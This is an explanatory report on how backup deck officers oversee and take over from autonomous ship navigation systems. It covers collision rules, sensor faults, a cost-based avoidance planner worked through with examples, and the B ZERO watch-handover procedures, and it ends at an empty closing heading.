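# Deck officers as backup to autonomous ships: taking over control and understanding the system's decisions

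## The backup officer's job and the four abilities it needs

An autonomous ship's navigation system uses sensors and software to do work a crew would otherwise do, such as spotting other ships, choosing a course around them and steering it, without a person at the controls. No such system can handle every situation at sea, so shipowners and regulators keep a backup officer. This is a qualified deck officer, on board or in a control centre ashore, who must take over when the system fails or signals that a person is needed. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets the safety rules for international shipping, reports in *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) that few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote control, though a growing number of trials have succeeded.

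### The officer of the watch and the collision rules

On an ordinary merchant ship, one deck officer at a time, called the officer of the watch, is responsible for safe navigation, usually for four hours. The officer acts for the master (the captain) and calls the master when in doubt. The officer keeps a lookout, checks the ship's position against the planned route, monitors the radar and electronic chart, answers the radio, and decides whether any ship nearby requires a change of course or speed. Steering by hand is a small part of the job, since autopilots have held the course on ocean passages for generations. An autonomous navigation system also takes over noticing what is happening around the ship and deciding what to do.

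The collision regulations (COLREGs), an international convention of 1972, set out which ship gives way and how. Every ship must keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. When two power-driven ships in sight of one another cross with a risk of collision, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way ship. It must act early and substantially and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead of the other. The other, the stand-on ship, must hold its course and speed, but it may act once the give-way ship is plainly failing to act, and must do so once the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone.

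These rules rest on good seamanship, the care that experienced mariners take as a matter of course. An officer who follows a rule to the letter is not excused for neglecting an ordinary precaution, and the regulations allow officers to depart from the rules to escape immediate danger. The regulations also do not define "early" in miles or "substantial" in degrees. Officers judge both from the ship, the water and the traffic, which is one reason programmers find the regulations hard to turn into code.

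To measure the risk, officers use two figures that a radar set calculates for each ship it tracks. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two ships will reach if both keep their present course and speed. The time until then is the TCPA. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own, then:

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

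CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Suppose a container ship is heading north at 12 knots. A tanker 6 nautical miles away, 4 miles to the east and 4.5 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. The tanker is to starboard, so the container ship must give way. The TCPA is about 21 minutes and the CPA about 0.35 miles, which most officers would find far too close in open water. If the container ship immediately turns 40 degrees to starboard, it passes behind the tanker and the CPA widens to about 2.4 miles. The same turn ten minutes later leaves 1.4 miles, and after fifteen minutes only 0.9. Real margins would be smaller, because the calculation ignores the time a ship needs to turn. It also assumes that the tanker keeps its course and speed. If the tanker alters course, the CPA and TCPA are wrong until the radar has tracked its new movement.

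### Four degrees of autonomy, and why the 2026 Code dropped them

Introductions to autonomous ships often begin with a scale of four degrees. IMO drew it up in 2018 for its regulatory scoping exercise, a review of how far existing shipping treaties could apply to such ships. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, set the scale out as follows:

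1. a ship with automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship.

The scale sorts ships mainly by where the people are, so it is a poor guide to the backup officer's work. IMO's full wording for degree one allows operations to run unsupervised at times, with seafarers on board ready to take control. Degree one can therefore include both a ship whose computer only suggests a turn and a ship whose computer makes the turn while an officer watches, although the two officers have quite different jobs.

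IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), voluntary since 1 July 2026, classifies a ship's functions instead of assigning the whole ship a degree of autonomy. Each function has a mode of operation, autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board, and the mode may change between phases of one voyage. For example, a ship might avoid collisions by itself in open water but leave that task to an officer when approaching port. The ship's documents must identify who or what performs each function, who supervises it, and from where. Shahbakhsh's *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* (2026) welcomed the change, arguing that a single label makes autonomy look more fixed and hierarchical than it is. gCaptain, a shipping news site, has still described the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, though the adopted text contains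 no such scale.

Under the definition IMO adopted, an autonomous function can determine actions without human intervention under specified conditions. The backup officer is needed when those conditions end, and also when the system makes a mistake within them. Friedman (2026), who worked from a draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, saw an apparent contradiction in requiring a human to oversee an autonomous function, and doubted whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted definition eases this difficulty by limiting autonomy to the specified conditions.

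### Three forms of the backup role

The officer may monitor the system from the bridge, which is the arrangement closest to an ordinary watch. The officer can look out of the windows, check the radar and feel the ship move, and has seen the traffic develop. The weakness is that little keeps the officer attentive when the system makes acceptable decisions hour after hour.

In another arrangement, the officer is on board but busy elsewhere or resting. The system calls the officer when the ship leaves its operating limits, which are the traffic, weather, waters and equipment state within which the system has approval to work alone. This officer arrives knowing little about the last half hour. The arrangement also depends on the system detecting that it has reached its limits, because otherwise it won't call the officer.

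In the third form, the officer works ashore, in front of screens, and is responsible for one ship or several. Zhang and colleagues distinguish an operator who keeps assessing the incoming information and decides whether to step in from one who stays on standby until the system asks. In their "six-ships concept", one person supervises up to six ships in quiet open water and checks each for about ten minutes an hour. Each ship then goes about fifty minutes without a check, while the crossing described above takes only 21 minutes to go from 6 miles to its closest point. Even an operator who is meant to assess information continuously would therefore depend on alarms for most of the hour. Zhang and colleagues add that current displays make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

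An officer working remotely loses what mariners call ship sense, the feel of the ship's motion and the view outside. Cameras restore only part of it. In a bridge-simulator comparison that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator with radar and a limited camera view slowed down before turning sharply in an encounter, a more cautious manoeuvre than the operator chose with radar alone. The operator reported that a full bridge view would have allowed an earlier assessment. One comparison cannot establish how common the effect is, but it suggests that an officer's decisions depend partly on the officer's location.

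### The four abilities

Whatever the form, the backup officer needs four abilities. The container ship and the tanker supply an example of each.

1. Interpreting the input data: the officer notices that the tanker's position on the display comes only from the tanker's own radio broadcast, with no radar echo to match, and looks for the ship through binoculars before trusting the CPA.
2. Understanding why the system chose an action: the system slows the container ship instead of turning it to starboard, and the officer works out that a fishing boat on that side has blocked the turn.
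3. Knowing the principles the system works by: the officer knows that this system predicts every other ship's path as a straight line, and so expects a bad plan if the tanker starts to turn towards a pilot station.
4. Resuming manual control: the officer disconnects the system and puts the ship into a 40-degree starboard turn while there is still more than a mile to spare.

Understanding why the planning software made a particular decision is easy to confuse with knowing how it works in general, but an officer can have one without the other. An officer who learned in a classroom how the software ranks routes may still be unable to tell why the ship has just slowed down. Another may read the reason off a good display but not know in what circumstances the software would fail.

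In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz offers a workable threshold for how well the person in charge must understand the system. That person must be able to judge whether an output is reliable under the conditions for which the system was designed, but need not be able to reconstruct every step of the computation. On this view, someone who merely receives or confirms the system's outputs is not overseeing it. This is a legal reading of the Code's text. Experiments would have to test whether officers can reach the threshold in the minutes available.

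The abilities do not matter equally in every case. Zhang and colleagues list five ways an unexpected situation can go. The system may detect the danger and propose a solution, which the operator either accepts or rejects in favour of steering by hand. The system may also detect the danger but find no solution, the operator may be the only one to detect it, or both may miss it. The harm from poor understanding is hardest to notice when the operator accepts a proposal, even though this looks like the easiest case, because a bad plan goes ahead unless the officer can see what is wrong with it. If the system misses the danger, the officer has no proposal to assess and can rely only on their own reading of the raw data.

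### Losing the picture

All four abilities draw on situation awareness, which is knowing what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. The standard definition, which IMO follows closely in the Code, has three levels. In the crossing, perception is seeing the tanker at 6 miles to starboard. Comprehension is realising that the container ship must give way. Projection is foreseeing that the tanker will cross half a mile ahead in about twenty minutes. An officer can have perception without comprehension or projection, and an accurate display guarantees only perception.

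A person who has not been steering or following events is out of the loop, and must rebuild all three levels of situation awareness before acting. They may have their hands on the controls within seconds but need minutes longer to understand the situation. Zhang and colleagues blame this state for many failed emergency handovers in highly automated systems. They also cite a 2018 model in which remote operators were significantly more likely than conventional ship operators to lose adequate situation awareness, though a model is weaker evidence than observation of working operators would be.

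Overreliance is a separate problem that can affect even an alert officer who is looking at the right screen. It means leaving the automation in charge, or accepting its output, when the available evidence points the other way. It can develop from reasonable expectations, since an officer who has watched a system handle five hundred crossings correctly has good grounds for expecting it to handle the next one. Too little trust is also a problem, because an officer who distrusts the system may take over needlessly and disrupt a sound manoeuvre that the other ship has already begun to respond to. An officer's trust should match what the system can do, which is hard to achieve without knowing the principles it works on.

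In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why these problems are so hard to prevent through design. Her argument is roughly that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also monitor the automation, although people are poor at watching for rare events, and must take over when it fails. But manual skill and ready recall of knowledge about the process fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the task needs more skill than usual.

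Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training that person. The first backup officers can rely on skills they acquired on conventional ships, but their successors may never have had the chance to acquire them. The argument is theoretical, and not all of it applies to ships. Officers gave up most hand steering long ago, and a ship in open water usually allows more time to respond than an aircraft or a chemical reactor. The argument applies most strongly to judging traffic, a skill that officers have until now used on every watch.

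### What each kind of evidence can show

Engineers who examine the navigation software can establish what data it uses and where its reasoning fails. An instructor can use their findings to decide which principles an officer ought to know, but not to judge whether any officer knows them. Analysts who break the takeover into steps can identify what the officer must find out and do, and in what order, though they often only estimate how long each step takes. Accident investigators study real crews under pressure and can trace an accident to a misread display or a late takeover, but they rarely study the occasions when an officer stepped in and no accident followed.

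Simulator experiments come closest to measuring the whole job. Researchers can give several officers the same crossing, time them, and count their necessary, unnecessary and missed interventions. But the officers know they are being tested, so they probably expect trouble sooner than they would on a quiet night at sea. Other experiments can isolate one ability, understanding why the system acted, by explaining its actions to only some of the officers. Officers who then score higher on questions about the system don't necessarily take over better.

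Evidence from ships in service and interviews with officers shows how people do the job day to day, including the shortcuts they take, but seldom includes measurements of skill. Rules and course syllabuses show what authorities and schools require of officers, which may be very different from what officers can do. To find out whether training improves any of the four abilities, researchers have to compare trained officers with untrained ones, or test the same officers before and after training. In either case, they should preferably test the officers again some months later, when the skill has had time to fade.

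## How the navigation system reaches a decision, and where it can go wrong

An autonomous navigation system reaches a decision in six steps. Sensors measure the ship and its surroundings. Tracking software combines the measurements into a list of targets, each with a position, course and speed. The system then works out which collision rule applies to each target, predicts where the target will go, chooses a manoeuvre, and sends it to the autopilot and the engine. Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, so a false position leads to a rudder command that looks normal. To catch the error, an officer needs evidence from outside the system, such as a look through the window or a reading from an instrument the system doesn't use.

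Makers cannot remove every such fault by testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which proves that a system always meets a requirement, from testing, which checks only some of its behaviours. Ship systems are too complex to verify exhaustively, and suppliers often deliver them as sealed software. Subsystems that each work as designed can also fail in combination. Sitorus and colleagues train a program to provoke collisions by steering other ships in a simulator. This directs the search towards weaknesses, but even if it finds no collision, one could still occur in an untested encounter.

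### Five inputs and how they fail

Radar measures the range and bearing of anything that reflects its pulses. Through the automatic identification system (AIS), ships broadcast their own identity, position, course and speed by radio. Cameras show what kind of object is present. A satellite receiver gives the ship's own position and movement, and a gyrocompass gives its heading.

| Input | Typical fault | Effect further down the chain | Independent check |
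|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Rain or waves mask a small boat, or return false echoes | No target to avoid, or a turn away from nothing | Adjust the clutter controls; search with binoculars |
| AIS | The other ship's broadcast is late, wrong or absent | A target in the wrong place, or still on its old course after a turn | Compare the AIS symbol with the radar echo |
| Cameras | Fog, darkness or glare; two ships on nearly the same bearing | A missed object, or the wrong identity or distance | Measure the range by radar; look out of the window |
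| Satellite position | Jamming, false signals or reflected signals | Own ship in the wrong place on the chart, so the system misjudges shoals | Radar range and bearing of a charted landmark; depth under the keel |
| Gyrocompass | Slow drift | A radar picture twisted against the chart, and wrong courses for other ships | Magnetic compass; bearing of two charted marks in line |

The main reason for combining the inputs is that they fail in different ways. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes AIS as slow to update, prone to signal loss and unable to detect anything that doesn't transmit. Radar detects objects that don't transmit, but waves and weather disturb it and its accuracy falls with distance. In February 2026, all 27 EU states, the European Commission and industry bodies including the International Chamber of Shipping (ICS) asked IMO to update its guidance on using AIS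 equipment, with the aim of making the data more accurate and reliable (ICS, *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne automatic identification systems*, 2026).

Faults in the ship's own position or heading are more serious than a bad reading on one target because they affect every target at once. A steady heading error rotates the whole radar picture without changing the distances in it. The radar's CPA can then stay about right while the system calculates the wrong courses for other ships, and it may therefore apply the wrong rule. A growing error is worse because it also creates false motion. If a gyrocompass drifts by one degree in ten minutes, an anchored ship 6 miles away appears to move sideways at about 0.6 knots. The display may still look normal, so researchers have used a drifting gyrocompass to test whether training helps officers notice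 a failing system.

Laying the radar image over the electronic chart is a quick way to check the ship's position and heading. *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) gives an example in which errors in position and heading misaligned the entire radar image with the chart, and the software matched buoy echoes to the wrong charted buoys. After the software roughly aligned the image with the chart, the matches were correct. An officer can make the same comparison by eye. If every echo is offset from its charted place by the same distance in the same direction, the satellite position is suspect. If the echoes are rotated around the ship, the gyrocompass is suspect. An officer ashore can make this comparison only if the ship transmits the radar image itself, not just the finished list of targets.

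### From echoes to a list of targets

Fusion software has to decide which AIS broadcast belongs to which radar echo. Liu and colleagues do this by measuring how far apart the two reports are, with each difference scaled by the error that is normal for that quantity:

D = √[(Δlatitude/σ₁)² + (Δlongitude/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

Each Δ is the difference between the AIS value and the radar value, and each σ is the typical size of such differences. The software rejects any pair with D above a set limit. From the remaining pairs, it selects the set of one-to-one matches with the smallest total D, then blends the two positions for each ship. The blend gives radar more weight at short range and AIS more at long range, because radar error grows with distance while AIS error stays fairly constant.

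At this stage, the system can swap the identities of two ships that are close together, putting a ferry's name and speed on a fishing boat's echo. Liu and colleagues describe another common fault: when AIS or radar drops out, many systems switch directly to the remaining source, and the target's position, speed and course jump, along with any CPA calculated from them. If the CPA changes suddenly while the other ship looks the same through binoculars, the officer should doubt the data before looking for a cause in the traffic.

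Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*, met these problems in a Norwegian fjord. Their autonomous boat, the 8-metre Telemetron, used only radar to avoid two other vessels. After each radar sweep, the tracking software calculated the probability that each possible target existed. It confirmed a target when this probability rose above 95% and dropped it when the probability fell below 10%. These limits are a compromise, because a higher confirmation limit delays the recognition of real ships and a lower drop limit lets false targets persist.

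In one run, the software displayed a single tug as two targets. The more hazardous target then vanished, and the other appeared to be crossing Telemetron's path. The boat made only a slight change in response, because its planner was designed to tolerate unreliable tracks. The tug's AIS reports could not confirm its true position, since AIS reports in these trials sometimes lagged, particularly during turns. The tracker was based on the assumption that ships hold nearly constant speed and direction, so it was more likely to lose a target just as that target began to manoeuvre.

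An officer can check the list by turning off the target symbols and counting the echoes underneath. An echo without a symbol may be a ship that the planner does not account for, and two symbols on one echo may be one ship listed twice.

### Which rule applies, and where the target will go

Programmers turn the collision regulations into tests on angles and distances. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes a planner that treats an encounter as head-on if the two ships' courses are within 22.5 degrees of exactly opposite and the target lies ahead. It treats an encounter as a crossing if the courses differ by more than 68.5 degrees. The planner applies these tests only within a chosen distance, defined as "close". Other designs use a state machine, software that assigns each encounter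 to one rule and keeps that classification until set conditions change. In *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019), the classification determines which rule-specific penalty the planner applies.

Because the limits between encounter types are sharp, a small error can change how the system classifies a borderline encounter. If the courses differ by 70 degrees, an error of 2 degrees in the target's estimated course can move the encounter out of the crossing category, and the planner may stop treating its own ship as the one that must give way. To check the classification, the officer can judge the other ship's aspect, from its hull by day and its lights at night, and decide which rule applies before reading the system's output. The system may also lack some rules. Johansen and colleagues left out narrow channels and traffic separation schemes, the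 one-way lanes in busy straits, and their rule test covered only head-on and crossing encounters, with an exception for overtaking. In fog, when ships cannot see one another, the regulations no longer divide them into stand-on and give-way ships, so an officer needs to know whether the software does the same.

Like the CPA, the simplest prediction assumes that each target keeps its present course and speed. A small error in course can lead to a large error in position. At 12 knots, a 3-degree error puts a ship about 0.2 miles from its expected place after twenty minutes. Johansen and colleagues' planner could also include alternative futures in which each target moved 1 metre per second faster or slower, or turned 3 degrees to either side. In one simulated crossing with six ships, the basic planner steered the ship through the traffic, but with the extra futures it stopped the ship and waited.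 Kufoalor and colleagues allowed more for turns to starboard than to port, and more for slowing than for speeding up, because ships obeying the rules usually turn to starboard or slow down when in danger.

Neither version can predict a turn that depends on local knowledge, so the officer should check the chart for places where the other ship is likely to turn, such as a bend in the channel or a fishing ground.

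### Choosing among 52 manoeuvres

The planner of Johansen and colleagues is worth following in full because its arithmetic is simple and because engineers still build on it. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, chose it for its prominence in maritime work and because its costs are easy to separate. Every five seconds or so, the planner does the following:

1. It lists 13 course changes, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, including no change.
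2. It combines each with four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full astern. This gives 52 candidates.
3. It simulates the ship's movement under each candidate, including the effects of wind and current, alongside the predicted paths of the targets.
4. It calculates a cost for each candidate.
5. It sends the candidate with the lowest cost to the autopilot, and starts again with fresh data.

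The cost of a candidate has this form:

H = max(C × R + κμ) + f + g

C × R is the collision term. C grows with the square of the speed at which the two ships approach each other, so a fast collision costs more than a slow one. R is the risk factor. It is zero while the target stays outside a safety distance, and inside that distance it is

R = (1/t) × (safety distance / predicted distance)⁴

where t is the time until that moment, so near dangers count for more than remote ones. With the exponent of 4 that Johansen and colleagues suggest, halving the distance makes the risk sixteen times greater.

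In the rule term, κμ, μ is 1 if the candidate breaks the head-on or crossing rule and 0 otherwise, and κ sets the size of the penalty. The deviation term, f, rises with the size of the course change and any reduction in speed, is larger for a turn to port than to starboard, and includes a penalty for abandoning the previous decision, to keep the ship from weaving. The last term, g, penalises running aground.

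The planner takes the maximum of the collision and rule terms over all targets and all predicted moments. It therefore penalises five equally close passes no more than one, although an officer would rightly regard five as much more dangerous. Setting the weights also requires judgement. Johansen and colleagues warn that tuning takes time because the settings affect one another, and that the choice involves economic, ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones.

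Evidence that the method works comes from simulations and trials with small craft. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* reports tests in the North Sea in which a predictive planner of this type used AIS data and found safe ways out of difficult encounters. In most cases the planner behaved much as an experienced mariner would expect, but the exceptions matter most to a backup officer.

### A crossing, with the costs written out

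Suppose the container ship and tanker from the earlier example are closer together. The container ship is heading north at 12 knots. The tanker is 4 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of it, heading west at 12 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes.

The table gives five of the candidates. The distances are calculated from the geometry, assuming immediate changes of course and speed. The costs are illustrative and assume a safety distance of 1 mile, a "close" distance of 1.5 miles and a simulation that runs 30 minutes ahead.

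| Candidate | CPA (miles) | Passes the tanker | Collision cost | Rule cost | Deviation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | Collides | 500 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| 15° to starboard | 0.74 | Astern | 60 | 100 | 5 | 165 |
| **30° to starboard** | **1.46** | **Astern** | **0** | **0** | **20** | **20** |
| 30° to port | 1.46 | Ahead | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.79 | Astern | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

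The planner turns 30 degrees to starboard. A 15-degree turn would bring the tanker inside the safety distance and leave it on the starboard bow when it comes within 1.5 miles, which counts as a breach of the crossing rule. Slowing gives the widest CPA of the five options, but the planner gives no credit for distance beyond the safety limit and applies a larger penalty for losing speed.

The planner rejected the port turn solely because turns in that direction carry a higher deviation cost. An officer would probably say it was rejected because a give-way ship should avoid crossing ahead, but the rule cost is zero. After a 30-degree turn to port, the two courses are only 60 degrees apart, below the 68.5 degrees that the crossing test requires. This matters if a shoal closes off the starboard side. Turning to port then has a lower cost (40) than slowing down (50), and the planner takes the container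 ship across the tanker's bow. Johansen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulation with six ships crossing from starboard. Their ship turned to port and passed ahead of five of them, because all of them stayed outside the "close" distance. They note that a lower penalty on speed changes could have made it slow down or stop instead.

The length of the simulation also affects the result. Kufoalor and colleagues set the planner to simulate 300 seconds ahead, which suited a nimble 8-metre boat. In this crossing, the ships would still be more than 4 miles apart after 300 seconds, so a planner with that setting would not yet detect anything to avoid.

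If the tanker is missing from the list of targets and everything else stays the same, each candidate keeps only its deviation penalty: 20 for the starboard turn, 40 for port, 50 for slowing and 0 for holding course. The planner therefore holds course. Its arithmetic is correct, and nothing triggers an alarm because its data show no other vessels. An officer who studied the penalties would find them consistent, and could tell that the decision is wrong only by seeing the tanker through the window or as a bare echo on the radar.

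Losing track of the tanker halfway through the manoeuvre could be just as dangerous, because this planner returns the ship to its planned route when no target requires a course change. If the track is lost ten minutes into the starboard turn, and the container ship steers 30 degrees back to its original line before resuming north, it comes within about 0.4 miles of the tanker instead of the 1.46 miles it had secured. Kufoalor and colleagues added a safeguard for targets that the planner has followed for long enough. When the track is lost, the planner gradually reduces the penalty it assigns to a collision with that target, since the radar is expected to find a real ship again soon. After a short period it discards the target, so the safeguard doesn't help if the ship stays undetected.

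### From the command to the rudder

The planner outputs a change to the course and engine settings. The autopilot adds the course change to the planned route's course and moves the rudder until the ship's measured course matches the result. A jammed rudder, a strong wind or an autopilot left in the wrong mode can keep the ship from moving as it did in the simulation. The planner recalculates every few seconds from the ship's new position, but if its model of the ship is wrong, it will repeat the same mistake each time.

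Whether stopping counts as safe can depend on whether the planner accounts for wind. Johansen and colleagues simulated a ship overtaking a slower vessel while four others closed in, two from each side, in a side wind of 5 metres per second. A planner that did not account for the wind would have stopped the ship. When the simulation included drift, stopping no longer counted as safe, and the planner made two turns to starboard instead.

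The officer can check the steering directly. The rudder indicator should move soon after the command, then the heading should change, and the compass bearing of the other ship should begin to change clearly. If the bearing stays steady while the range falls, the ships are still on course to collide, whatever the planner has calculated. Most radar sets can also show the result of a proposed turn before the ship makes it. This can reveal a bad choice of manoeuvre by the planner, but it relies on the radar's own tracks, so any error in them also affects the test.

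### Components that learn from examples

The table shows the reasons for the starboard turn, but nothing comparable shows the reasons for a neural network's output. A neural network is a program with a very large number of internal weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match examples. Given a camera image, it might output "sailing boat" with a score of 0.8. No single weight represents the mast or the hull, and a high score in good weather doesn't guarantee a reliable one in sleet. Zhang and colleagues add that gaps in the training data can bias the results, and that the network's opacity makes it hard for both operators and nearby crews to predict what the ship will do.

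Reinforcement learning extends the problem from detection to steering. A program tries manoeuvres in a simulator, receives rewards for keeping clear and obeying the rules, and learns which action to take in which situation. Engineers write the rewards, which can look much like the costs in Johansen's planner. But the planner calculates its costs at sea, for every candidate manoeuvre, before it acts, while a learned controller has used its rewards in training and may simply output a rudder command. In that case, the list of rewards records what the designers wanted but may not explain why the ship has just turned.

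In *Autonomous ships are on the horizon*, the Norwegian research institute SINTEF judged learned systems well suited to lookout work, such as identifying objects and estimating distances, but not ready to make safety-critical decisions. Its example was several ships meeting at close quarters. The system's training has probably not included that exact situation, so its decision would be a guess. SINTEF's first demand was for methods that warn the user when the system's output is uncertain. The case for learning is strongest in detection, because nobody can write rules for recognising every boat in every light. For steering, supporters of learning can argue that a system trained on the manoeuvres of experienced captains may behave more like the ships around it than one that minimises a formula.

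Readable costs also have limits in practice. A planner that recalculates 52 totals every five seconds produces far more numbers than anyone on watch can follow. Jose and colleagues therefore translate the costs into terms such as CPA or a rule number, and compare the chosen manoeuvre with a rejected one. Many systems also use a learned detector to supply targets to a conventional planner. An officer can then use the costs to understand how the ship avoided the listed targets, but not why something is missing from the list.

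### What recent ships and products use

Makers disclose more about what their systems do than about how those systems reach decisions. Telemetron, a boat owned by Maritime Robotics, is an exception. Maritime Robotics states in *Field Demos of Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that the boat has run two predictive planners developed at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, including the version that Kufoalor and colleagues tested. Kongsberg Maritime, a large equipment maker, helped fund the original research, but this does not show that its products contain the planner.

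In Japan, The Nippon Foundation (2026) reports that four ships in its MEGURI2040 project have passed government inspection and begun commercial voyages using automated navigation. The inspections cover sensors and planners that generate avoidance routes. The Japanese shipping company NYK (2026) describes such a planner on the ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* but does not give its method. The Nippon Foundation (2024) gives more detail about a system that the shipping company K Line used in an earlier trial. The system predicts collisions with a geometrical method called Obstacle Zone by Target, which marks areas that another ship is likely to block. It then offers the operator up to two routes that take the collision regulations into account. An officer can check a marked area against the radar, so this system is closer to the readable kind.

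The Japanese project also judges planners partly by human opinion. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) requires that the planner safely avoid the other ship in every one-on-one encounter and that it not endanger surrounding crewed ships. Experts currently assess the calculated results against both requirements.

Commercial descriptions are vaguer. Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026) covers several products, including a collision-avoidance system that the German maker Anschütz checked in more than 250 scenarios, and VOYAGER AI, from the British firm Robosys. SEA.AI sells computer vision, which today generally means neural networks. Robosys reports that it compared its software's routes with those of people in a bridge simulator, and that the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range. The report doesn't explain why the software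 chose those routes. An officer can't tell from the "AI" in a product's name whether a neural network picks the manoeuvre, detects the traffic, or does both. The descriptions also omit the safety distance, how far ahead the system predicts, and what it does when a target vanishes. An officer would have to get those details from the maker or from training on that particular system.

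## How a watch is handed from system to officer, and how long it takes

A backup officer who has been asleep or doing paperwork must reach the bridge and take in the traffic before they can check anything. The partners in the German research project B ZERO wanted a cargo ship to sail for up to eight hours with nobody on the bridge while the crew stayed on board. *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch From an Autonomous Navigation System* (Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz, 2021) sets out procedures for handing the watch back to an officer, based on how crews already change the watch and call the master.

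Hochgeschurz and colleagues had planned to observe officers in a simulator and on the test ship, but the pandemic prevented it. Instead they drew flow charts from the shipping company's handover checklist and a standard procedure for calling the master, then corrected the charts in online interviews with four officers. All four had at least 12 years' experience, and two had also served as masters. The researchers and the system's developers then adapted the charts to an automated watch in three workshops. People who know the work designed the procedure, but nobody had yet used it to take over a ship. The researchers also warn that people often can't recall every step of a routine task.

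### Operating limits as the trigger

In this design, the officer does not supervise the system while the ship is inside its operating limits. In *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition of a periodically unattended bridge*, Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel (2025) describe B ZERO's limits as thresholds for navigation, the environment, the state of the ship and the system's own decision-making.

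Some limits are visible on the passage plan. If the system may not enter shallow water, the officer knows before departure roughly when the ship will get there. The end of the eight hours is equally predictable. Hochgeschurz and colleagues call these expected exits. Nobody can time an unexpected exit in advance, such as one caused by traffic too complex for the system to resolve.

A threshold is easy to write for water depth but harder for difficult traffic. If the planner calculates a cost for each manoeuvre, engineers could have the system call the officer whenever even the lowest cost exceeds a set limit. The system would then call the officer for a crowded crossing, but not for a tanker missing from the target list.

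*Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO*, published by the test ship's owner, Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement, describes the officer's job a little differently. Officers monitor the ship while also doing other tasks. An officer who checks the ship every 15 minutes will need less time to take over than one who has been asleep, so a company has to decide which of these it expects before it can say how much warning is enough.

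### The two procedures side by side

The table follows the order in which Hochgeschurz and colleagues list the steps.

| Step | Expected takeover | Unexpected takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Display shows whether the ship is inside its limits, whether the system is in control, whether an officer is on the bridge, instructions for the crew, and the current situation | The same, without the crew instructions |
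| 2 | Officer confirms identity and fitness to take over | Officer confirms identity |
| 3 | Officer signs any changes to the master's orders | **Officer takes control** |
| 4 | Display shows the state of bridge equipment and engine, hazardous work on board, and anything that limits manoeuvring | The same, without the work on board |
| 5 | Display shows position and traffic, with the collision rules that apply | The same, plus the critical target, nearby hazards, room to manoeuvre, weather, tide and current |
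| 6 | Officer can look up further information | System recommends one or more manoeuvres |
| 7 | Officer completes checklists and logbook | Officer accepts or changes a recommendation, or rejects it and steers by hand |
| 8 | **Officer takes control** | Display reviews the manoeuvre |

In an expected takeover, control passes last because there is no time pressure. The ship is still inside its limits, so the system can keep the watch for as long as the officer needs, just as an officer going off duty stays until the relieving officer is satisfied. If the system is in the middle of a manoeuvre, the handover waits until the manoeuvre is finished. These takeovers might also give officers regular practice, which Hochgeschurz and colleagues suggest as a way to slow the loss of skill.

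In an ordinary change of watch, the officer going off duty looks at the relief and judges whether that person is awake, sober and well. This check has no obvious replacement when a system hands over the watch, because a log-in proves only the relief's identity. Hochgeschurz and colleagues left open how the system would establish that the officer is fit for duty.

The unexpected takeover was modelled on an emergency the interviewed officers knew well, in which another ship fails to give way and their own ship must act quickly. Control passes to the officer at the third step so that they can turn at once if necessary. Signatures and checklists can be left until the danger is over.

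The drawback is that the officer takes control before the display has presented the traffic. A master called to the bridge of a conventional ship is in a better position, because the officer of the watch remains responsible until the master expressly takes over, and then stays to keep a lookout, answer the radio and say what the other ship did two minutes ago. In the B ZERO version, the officer's only support is a system that has just left its operating limits. The change of watch is therefore a good model for an expected takeover, but calling the master is a weaker model for an unexpected one.

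Another difficulty is that the recommended manoeuvre comes from the same system that called the officer. The display also shows traffic the system has already processed, as a combined sensor picture with the CPA, TCPA and AIS details of the critical target. The recommendation may be based on an error if the system raised the alarm because two radar tracks had swapped identities, but it may be perfectly sound if the wind had only risen past a cautious threshold. The officer therefore needs to know the reason for the call early. B ZERO's electronic logbook, a portable device that also carries the alarm, is meant to give that reason, so the officer could start thinking about it on the way to the bridge.

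### What B ZERO tested afterwards

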